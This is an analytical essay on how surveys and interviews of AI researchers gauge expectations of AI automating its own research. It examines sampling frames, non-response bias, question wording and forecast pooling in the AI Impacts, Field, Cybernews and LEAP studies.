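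People who play down the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, who says that no slowdown will happen, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. University researchers depend on grants, and one company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics can't discuss these scenarios without risking their funding. People with a stake hold most of the direct evidence, so it is better to separate what they have seen from what they predict than to ignore them. Outsiders can ask for records of what they have seen.

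### Twenty-five interviews

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 people to discuss whether AI would automate AI research and what would follow, and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven came from a literature search for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", which found inventors of research tools as well as critics and defenders of the explosion scenario. Eight came from workshops at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

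Seven participants worked at a frontier company (defined in the paper as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The remaining five worked at other technology companies or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, people feared that society would not adapt in time. At least 11 of the 20 also expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, since such doubts appear in 16 of the transcripts. The result therefore should not be counted as 20 votes for an intelligence explosion. People can doubt explosive growth and still consider automation a severe risk, because AI that only doubled the pace of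 research could still leave regulators behind or give one company a dangerous lead.

Company researchers and academics disagreed about how hard automation would be. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with the rare idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

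Company employees and academics each had an explanation for the other's views. Those from the companies said they had watched progress up close. One former employee recalled that colleagues had heard the arguments against further progress two years earlier, and two years before that, and had seen them turn out to be false. People from the companies also said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. Academics said that decades of broken promises about AI had made their culture sceptical, and that criticism earns respect in it. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject of self-improving AI risked looking like a crackpot. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers themselves mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies.

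If first-hand experience convinces people who join a company, their opinion carries information that outsiders lack, but if they were already convinced when they applied, counting them adds little. Field and colleagues interviewed each person once, so their study can't separate the two explanations. A survey that questioned the same people before and after they changed jobs could test whether academics become more convinced after joining a company, as the first explanation predicts. Under either explanation, colleagues are likely to share one another's mistakes, and participants did report that the people around them mostly thought as they did.

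The paper's counts are a bit rough. According to one passage, all but one participant accepted that autonomous improvement is possible, but another says two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected companies to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use, while the results section gives the figure as half of 20. The first author devised the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts for the charts. Whether one person or two rejected the possibility hardly affects the main findings, but the discrepancy shows how much judgement is involved in counting opinions expressed in conversation.

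Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. Their sample wasn't random, and they wanted to learn why people hold their views, which interviews do well. They also asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, but the literature search could not have found a researcher who thinks the subject isn't worth a paper. These limits are easy to leave out when repeating a result elsewhere. Field (2026) opens *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, written for a general audience, by saying that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. The interviews behind that sentence include seven current employees of such companies.

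### From 20,000 authors to 1,580 opinions

Most public claims about what AI researchers think go back to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, cited it on TVW. He said the median view among the researchers surveyed was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered outcomes short of extinction. How much the figure shows about expert opinion also depends on who those researchers were.

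A survey draws its respondents from a list called a sampling frame. AI Impacts lists everyone who published at certain venues in a given year and whose email address it can find. In 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. According to its wiki, it emailed 20,066 addresses that year, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

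For the next round, in December 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who responded, which left 1,580 to analyse. The same number appears in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. If the people invited by mistake were as likely to respond as everyone else, they also made up nearly a quarter of those invited, and the response rate among the intended researchers was still about 10%.

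Even a perfect response rate would not have included people missing from the list. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws names from. Failed email addresses may add to the problem, since a university address often stops working when its owner leaves for a company. This is a problem for questions about an intelligence explosion, because the missing people are the ones who see AI taking over AI research.

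Underrepresenting company researchers makes little difference to a simple head count, though. Suppose they are 10% of the profession but only 3% of the sample, and 70% of them expect an explosion, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true share is then 34%, and the survey would report 31%. The survey loses more information by weighting all authors equally, whether they specialise in tumour scans or run automated experiments. This would still be true if every company researcher replied.

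The answers, from December 2024, were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. By then, the companies' reported automation figures had risen sharply.

### What the people who didn't answer might think

Non-response bias is the error caused when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't. The simplest way to see how large it could be is to assume nothing about what the non-respondents think.

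Suppose 29% of the 2023 respondents, about 806 of 2,778, hold some view. If none of the 15,681 people who did not respond hold it, the share among everyone AI Impacts reached is 806 out of 18,459, or 4%. If all of them hold it, the share is 89%. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the true share is within that range. The margin of error for a random sample of this size would be less than two percentage points, but it covers only chance variation in who is sampled.

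Neither extreme is believable, since it would require the silent people to be unanimous. A more useful calculation asks how much likelier people with the view are to answer. If they are k times as likely as people without it, and they make up a share s of the sample, then

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If 29% of respondents hold the view, the true share is 17% if people who hold it are twice as likely to answer as those who don't, and 45% if they are half as likely. For the true share to be 5%, they would have to be nearly eight times as likely to answer. The sample therefore gives some information about the profession, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 29% from 35%.

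The worst-case bounds are wide, but they rule out a consensus for the view among the people AI Impacts contacted. The upper bound, which assumes that every researcher who did not answer holds the view, is 89%, short of the 95% that Vickers requires. The lower bound barely allows a consensus against the view, and only if nearly all of the majority who did not answer reject it.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' sample

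AI Impacts assigns different versions of a survey question to respondents at random, so only a fraction of them answer each version. It has pointed this out in reply to critics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who misread the survey when they objected that few people answered the much-quoted question about extinction. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered some version of one question that mentioned extinction, and 95% answered some version of another. Because the assignment was random, the people who answered each version should resemble the respondents as a whole.

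Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. This is evidence against the suspicion that unconcerned researchers quit when they see questions about catastrophe.

AI Impacts also defends the response rate as normal. It cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This shows that AI Impacts did about as well as other survey teams, but not that the bias is small, because a survey with a normal response rate can still leave out people with different opinions.

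The more serious worry is that people who fear AI are keener to take part. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is probably true of AI safety researchers, a handful of whom wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. It gives several reasons to think the effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the pages it linked to didn't emphasize risk. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and many of them probably leave before the third page, where extinction first comes up. Safety researchers would almost certainly call their subject a particular interest, and only 10.3% of respondents did, so safety researchers can't make up much more than that share.

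AI Impacts' best evidence that its results don't just reflect the views of enthusiasts comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer on the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. But this check only compares people who responded, and a researcher who has never thought about the subject but fills in the form for $50 may differ from one who deletes the email. The result is also about extinction, and belief in an intelligence explosion might affect people's willingness to answer differently.

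Bias could run in the opposite direction if people who oppose the survey refuse to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Twelve used it, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve replies out of many thousands are too few to show how common such boycotts are, but AI Impacts uses 10% of non-respondents as a rough and probably high estimate. If 10% of non-respondents in 2023 were boycotting the survey and all of them rejected the view in the example, and the rest resembled the respondents, the true share would be 27% instead of 29%.

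Demographic differences in who responded look just as harmless. Women answered at about 66% of the average rate in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were about a tenth of the people contacted, so even if their opinions differed from men's by 20 percentage points, their lower response rate would shift the total by less than one point. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also answered less often. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their lower response rate makes the published results less alarming. AI Impacts could look up these traits for people who didn't answer, but not their opinions.

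The survey team, AI Impacts, has also drawn suspicion because it has ties to the AI safety community and its funders might welcome alarming results. AI Impacts replies that it finds money for this work easily and spends much of it on paying respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 it also sent invitations under several combinations of names and logos and saw no systematic difference in response, though it admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. These are good replies to the charge that it rigged the sample, but they don't rule out that a shared outlook within the team influenced the questions.

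In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter worked out that respondents to the 2023 survey had been paid about $138,000 in total, and suggested instead writing to a random 4,000 people and offering each a much higher sum, such as $100. If the higher payment raised the response rate to 35%, 1,400 people would respond, at a cost of about $140,000. The worst-case range for a 29% result would shrink from 4–89% to 10–75%. The sample would be half the size, but random error would still be under three percentage points. It is unknown whether $100 would persuade that many researchers to respond.

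AI Impacts says it could still run a related experiment, paying some people much more than $50 to see what changes. If people who respond only for the larger sum gave the same answers as everyone else, that would be better evidence that the bias is small than any of the current arguments.

### A larger survey and a smaller one

According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a sample 53% larger than AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, but a response rate of 4%. Those figures imply about 4,250 respondents and more than 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts adds that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, weren't transparent about how they chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. These criticisms come from another survey team, which later excluded 23% of its own 2024 responses,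 though it gave a reason. Still, the 2025 survey had a lower response rate, and its 1,500 extra respondents don't make up for that.

Much smaller surveys also make headlines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The figures match a survey by the online publication Cybernews, in which 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* dates the Cybernews survey's release to late October.

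Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. They had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, though these could be preprints that hadn't been peer reviewed. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America, and their specialities ranged from AI alignment to planning and autonomous systems. Playtech warns that the results don't represent a scientific consensus.

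The table shows how far a result of 29% could be from the truth in each study if we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer.

| Study | People invited | People who answered | Response rate | Possible share among all those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | 4–89% |
| Portfolio's figures for AI Impacts, 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 3–93% |
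| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | Over 100,000 (implied) | About 4,250 | 4% | 1–97% |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 182 | 25 | 14% | 4–90% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Not reported by Playtech | 103 | Unknown | Unknown |

Even if the 103 people had been a random sample of all AI researchers, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of almost ten points. Without knowing how many people were invited, nobody can work out how much larger the error might be.

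The Cybernews sample also shows that an authorship requirement does little to ensure that respondents know what frontier systems can do. About 27 of the 103 thought that recursive self-improvement already exists. Anthropic, which has far better access to the evidence and a commercial incentive to exaggerate its progress, wrote in June that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided. Part of the difference is that Cybernews used a looser definition, asking about systems that help to create better versions of themselves with little human intervention. But most of the 27 have presumably never had inside access to a frontier company, and the survey gives their answers the same weight as it would give an insider's.

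## How the wording of a question shapes the reported opinion

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the result would depend on the questions. The closest thing to a vote on the intelligence explosion is a single question that AI Impacts has used since 2016, which 299 people answered in 2023. Depending on how someone groups those answers, they can accurately report either that most respondents don't call the idea unlikely or that 71% don't call it likely.

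### What the 299 people read

In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked respondents how likely they found an argument to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The five possible answers were quite unlikely (0–20%), unlikely (21–40%), about even chance (41–60%), likely (61–80%) and quite likely (81–100%).

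The argument is conditional on AI doing nearly all research and development, so a researcher who thinks this will never happen can still accept the argument. To get the probability of an intelligence explosion from an answer, we would have to multiply it by the chance that the condition comes true. The condition is also broader than anything AI companies report about themselves, since research and development includes drug trials and battery chemistry.

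The second step uses the word "could", so someone who gives a tenfold speed-up only a 30% chance may be quite sure that it could happen. "Broadly correct" is also open to interpretation, because respondents have to decide for themselves whether the argument is broadly correct if progress becomes only four times faster. And a respondent who accepts the first step but rejects the second has to give a single answer for both.

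A hypothetical researcher, Carla, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all research and development by 2050. If it does, she gives a 30% chance to a speed-up of more than ten times within five years, 40% to a speed-up of between three and ten times, and 30% to anything smaller.

| How Carla might read the question | Her probability | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will all this happen by 2050? | 20% × 30% = 6% | Quite unlikely |
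| If AI does nearly all research and development, will progress become more than ten times faster? | 30% | Unlikely |
| If it does, will something broadly like this happen, say a threefold speed-up or more? | 70% | Likely |
| Is a tenfold speed-up a real possibility, as "could" implies? | Over 80% | Quite likely |

Only the first reading is clearly a mistake, because it ignores the "if". Carla could tick four of the five boxes without changing her mind.

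The labels are a smaller problem. The top answer is labelled "quite likely", which in British English can be weaker than "likely", and the summary in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls that answer "very likely". But the percentages beside the labels should have kept most respondents from misreading them.

### One table and its headlines

AI Impacts used the same wording in each of the rounds below. (The article in Portfolio on the 2024 round covers the predicted dates but not this question.)

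| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The 2016 column uses the figures from AI Impacts' pages. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the published paper on that survey round, reports 21% for "about even" and 26% for "quite unlikely", which differ too little from the column's figures to matter.

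The top three answers for 2023 add up to 53%, which is the share of AI researchers who think an intelligence explosion is at least 41% likely. The share who would have said 50% or more could be anything from 29% to 53%, because the 24% who chose the middle answer, "about even", ticked a box and never gave a number. Many of them probably meant exactly 50%, but if all of them did, only 29% of researchers think the argument for an intelligence explosion is more likely right than wrong. AI Impacts correctly described its 2022 table as showing that 54% chose "about even" or higher, which corresponds to a probability above 40%.

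The 53% headline also presents an opinion about a conditional argument as a forecast. And with 299 respondents, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points, so 53% wouldn't establish a majority even if the headline were worded correctly.

Several other summaries of the same column are also accurate. Of the respondents, 71% did not call the argument likely, and 53% did not call it unlikely. While 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely, 77% gave it a chance of more than 20%. An advocate and a critic could each choose a true summary and leave readers with opposite impressions. A fair summary is that opinion leans somewhat against the argument, since nearly half of the respondents called it unlikely, under a third called it likely, and the rest were in between.

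The mean also depends on where in each box we assume people's opinions lie. If we give everyone the midpoint of the box they ticked, the mean for 2023 is about 44%. It would be 34% if everyone were at the bottom of their box and 54% if everyone were at the top.

### Shared uncertainty or rival camps

A mean of 44% can come from very different sets of answers. If all researchers put the chance at 44%, they agree with each other but are unsure about the world, which suggests that the evidence is inconclusive. If 42% of researchers say 90% and the remaining 58% say 10%, the mean is still about 44%, but hardly anyone is unsure and at least one camp must be badly wrong. An outsider would then do well to find out what each camp thinks the other has overlooked.

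In 2023, about a quarter of respondents chose the middle box, and nearly as many chose each of the two boxes below it. Shared uncertainty would have concentrated answers in the middle box, and rival camps would have left it nearly empty. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, is about 25 percentage points. It would be about 40 in the two-camp profession and about 28 if people had picked boxes at random, so the real answers look more like a scatter than like a profession with a common view or two opposed ones. The only clear pattern is that few respondents (9%) chose the top box, "quite likely".

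At most a quarter of the respondents expressed something like fifty-fifty doubt. Some of them may have had no opinion, since the list of answers had no "don't know". Some of the spread in answers probably comes from different readings of the question. If Carla can honestly give three different answers, three people who share her beliefs could each give a different one, and they would appear in the table as disagreeing about AI. A follow-up question with an exact threshold would show how much of the spread comes from these different readings.

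Another part of the survey better shows each respondent's uncertainty. AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. Many researchers have both hopes and fears about superhuman AI, so sorting them into camps would misdescribe them.

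The mean answer on the intelligence explosion argument has hardly changed (44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023), although researchers came to expect human-level AI considerably sooner over the same years. The question is about what would happen if AI took over research, so a researcher can expect this to happen sooner without changing her mind about what would follow.

### Other questions about the same speed-up

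AI Impacts asked each person one of three questions on this subject. Two of the questions, each answered by a separate group of about 300 people, assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

One question was how likely machine intelligence is to make technology improve dramatically faster worldwide ("e.g. by a factor of ten"). In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 20% for within two years of HLMI and 80% for within thirty years. The other question was about machines vastly better than humans at all professions, where "vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Its median answers in 2023 were 10% for within two years and 60% for within thirty.

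The 80% median is much higher than the first question's mainly because it covers thirty years. If the chance of a dramatic speed-up builds steadily between the two dates, the medians imply roughly 30% within five years of HLMI, which is below the 41–60% box containing the first question's median answer. The comparison is crude, because the five years in the first question are the time the acceleration takes and needn't start at HLMI. The first question may well get higher answers because "could" and "broadly correct" are easy to agree with. It also assumes that AI systems *do* nearly all research, whereas AI Impacts told people to think of HLMI in terms of "feasibility, not adoption". Companies might take years to start using machines that are good enough.

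The "e.g." also makes the factor of ten only an example, so a respondent who considers a fourfold increase dramatic could answer 80% while thinking a tenfold increase unlikely.

Researchers also rated a dramatic speed-up as more likely than vastly superior machines at both dates. This is reasonable if they think a great many machines slightly better than people would be enough to speed up research. They could then expect explosive progress without expecting anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

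A more exact question got lower estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, gave 8%. Both figures are far below the 44% for the tenfold speed-up of technology in general, even though the forecasters were considering only a threefold speed-up, and only in AI. They were also estimating whether the speed-up would happen soon, with no "if" or "could" in the question.

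The forecasters' estimate rose to 18%, evidently from the superforecasters' 8%, when they considered scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So adding this condition removes more than half of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In comparisons between surveys, whether a question includes a condition may matter more than who answered it.

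In 2022 AI Impacts also asked a question that bears on the mechanism of an intelligence explosion without mentioning one. It asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much researcher effort. The median answer was 25%. If halving the effort cuts the pace by a quarter, then λ, the exponent on research labour in the growth model, is about 0.4. Ana's forecast of an explosion used 1.40. The implied value is actually higher than 0.4, because a field that had moved more slowly would have had more easy discoveries left, but the answer doesn't show how much higher. The advantage of a question like this is that few respondents would notice which side of the debate their answer helps.

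A looser question gets more agreement. In the Cybernews survey, according to Playtech, another 21.4% of respondents expected recursive self-improvement within two years, on top of the quarter who said it already exists, and only 2.9% said never. Higher agreement would not be surprising, because Cybernews asked whether there is a loop, while AI Impacts asked whether the loop leads to a tenfold acceleration.

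### Every task or every occupation

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording that shouldn't matter. The largest known one in these surveys concerns the date of human-level AI. AI Impacts asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

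An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but respondents put it many decades later. The table gives the year by which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
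| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and in 2023 it received 1,714 answers to one and 774 to the other, so neither the choice of respondents nor chance can explain a gap of 69 years. The effect of wording is also large compared with the effect of real events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the HLMI date became 13 years earlier, which is about a fifth of the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

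The gap between the two groups is much smaller for early dates. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and Grace reports 2037 as the date for a 10% chance of full automation. Those dates are ten years apart, while the dates for a 50% chance are most of a century apart.

According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large and thinks that differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. One plausible guess is that the word "task" brings to mind something short and self-contained, such as translating a page, while "all occupations" makes people think of the hardest case, perhaps a nurse or a diplomat. If so, the people who answered about tasks forgot the hard cases, and 2116 is the more considered answer. But people who imagine a diplomat may also be thinking about whether anyone would accept a machine in the job, which is separate from whether a machine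 could do it. In that case, 2047 is closer to what researchers believe about the technology. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and averaging the two dates would produce a forecast that neither group made.

The gap between the two dates weakens any argument that rests on only one of them. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" and "AI researchers don't expect machines to be able to do all jobs until the next century" are both fair reports of the same survey. A researcher with a settled view would give compatible answers to both questions, so the size of the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one while reading, partly from the wording.

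AI Impacts deserves some credit for asking about more than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If it had asked only about HLMI, it would have published a single date and nobody could have seen the inconsistency. A survey that words each question only one way looks more consistent only because it hasn't tested other wordings.

Not every change of wording has such effects. In 2023 AI Impacts used four versions of its question about human extinction or something similarly bad, and three had a median of 5%. The fourth, which gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", had a median of 10%. It should have received the lower number, since losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts saw the same reversal in 2022 and suggested that it was either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific story more probable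 than the general claim that includes it. Noise is the less likely explanation now that the reversal has appeared again in a larger sample.

Asking an open question changes the reported opinion more than rewording a closed one does. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Portfolio reports that when another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one. The samples and methods differed, and the results don't contradict each other, because a person can give disaster a 10% chance and still name deepfakes as their main concern. But the two figures, seen separately, give very different impressions of how worried researchers are.

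### Years, probabilities and the pooled curve

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents asked about HLMI gave the years by which the chance of it existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had a complete forecast in mind, the two methods would give the same result.

Each method may bias the answers in its own way. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that it will get that high, which doesn't suit someone who thinks HLMI may never come. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years invites people to start with a low probability and raise it a little each time, whatever the dates are. Neither method is clearly neutral, so AI Impacts uses both and combines the results.

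AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve gives that person's probability for every future year. AI Impacts then averages the curves, and the "50% by 2047" in the headlines means that the average curve crosses 50% in 2047.

Pooling in this way uses everyone's answers and keeps a few people with extreme dates from dominating, but it can hide disagreement in the same way as a mean of 44%. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years and another thinks there is a 50% chance within 100, and each assumes a constant chance per year. The average of their curves reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first researcher puts the chance at 84% and the second puts it at 16%.

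The curve-fitting also extrapolates. People who gave probabilities were asked about nothing beyond 40 years, so if they were still below 50% at 40 years, their 50% date comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose two people both give a 20% chance within 40 years, but the first gives 5% for 10 years and 11% for 20, while the second gives 2% and 6%. The first person's curve reaches 50% after roughly 120 years and the second's after roughly 80, because a curve that starts lower has to rise faster to reach the same 20%. So the person who is more sceptical about the next two decades ends up with the earlier date. Dates well into the next century, such as 2116, depend partly on such extrapolations and are much less certain than an exact year makes them look.

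AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", a condition that headlines usually omit. A researcher who fears a world war or a long halt to AI research therefore had to ignore that risk when giving a date.

### When a panel forecasts its own opinion

Some forecasting questions have no measurable outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks, so the result is relevant to an intelligence explosion. The institute therefore asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

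The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 a reader objected that panelists had forecast a share of votes, and that there was no way to derive a probability from it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

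A panelist's forecast of the vote can differ widely from her own probability of rapid progress. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to be impressed enough to vote for "rapid", would answer 23% even though her probability of rapid progress is zero. Another panelist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 95% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. He would also answer 23%, since 10% of 95 plus 90% of 15 is 23. A third might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect everyone to judge correctly either way, which would produce the same answer, so the data could not distinguish the three.

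The choice of scenarios adds another difficulty, because a panelist who expects less progress by 2030 than the slow scenario describes has no matching option and has to predict votes for the nearest one. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, a point raised in the discussion around *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site whose users tend to be optimistic about AI, put the arrival of a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, though their question is more detailed and not quite equivalent.

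Forecasting the panel's later vote turns a vague question into one that the institute can eventually score, and panelists who know this have a reason to think carefully. This works best when the panel's later judgement is likely to be nearly unanimous, because then the expected share of votes and the probability of the event are almost equal.

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on the panel's judgement, because AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree on this before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050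 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and whose median date is 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. If the other 40% is spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2062.

The vote also depends on experts recognizing that a system meets the definition, which may happen well after the system exists. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, under a looser definition that required only the ability of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If experts can disagree this much about current systems, LEAP's majority could form years after the first system meets its definition, or never form because members read the definition differently.

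Comparing LEAP's 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 shows how little a date conveys on its own. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so it should be harder to reach than LEAP's AGI and come later. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put it eight years earlier, in answers given about a year and a half before LEAP's. They were a different group and were told to ignore disruptions. Their date is where an average curve crosses 50%, whereas LEAP's is a median that excludes every future in which the panel hasn't agreed by 2100.

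## How well AI experts have forecast AI

Trust in a date such as 2042 or 2050 should depend partly on how well the people who gave it have forecast before. AI researchers have made public predictions about their field since the 1950s, and they have erred in both directions. Some of the field's founders predicted human-level machines decades too early, while most of the specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament greatly underestimated what AI would achieve by 2025.

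### When expert intuition becomes reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professional judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were excellent. Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found that they mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

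Nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, because the signs existed and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

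A person can also be an expert at one task but not at a related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An AI engineer who guesses which of two training methods will work better often finds out within days, and may make hundreds of such guesses. If she also predicts that human-level AI will arrive by 2047, she'll find out only once whether she was right, perhaps after she retires. No intelligence explosion has happened yet, so nobody has had any practice at forecasting one.

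Regularity is harder to judge. Some measures of AI progress have followed smooth trends for years, so forecasters can extrapolate them to next year. Over twenty years, progress also depends on investors, governments, wars and ideas that nobody has had yet. Long-range AI forecasting therefore fails the feedback condition outright, and probably fails the regularity condition beyond the first few years.

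Researchers can sometimes improve their forecasts by calculating dates instead of intuiting them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between human judges and simple formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which the formulas did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the rest were ties. But they add that a formula needs a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it won't soon become obsolete. A researcher extrapolating a benchmark score has past scores to work from, but there are no past intelligence explosions to base a forecast on.

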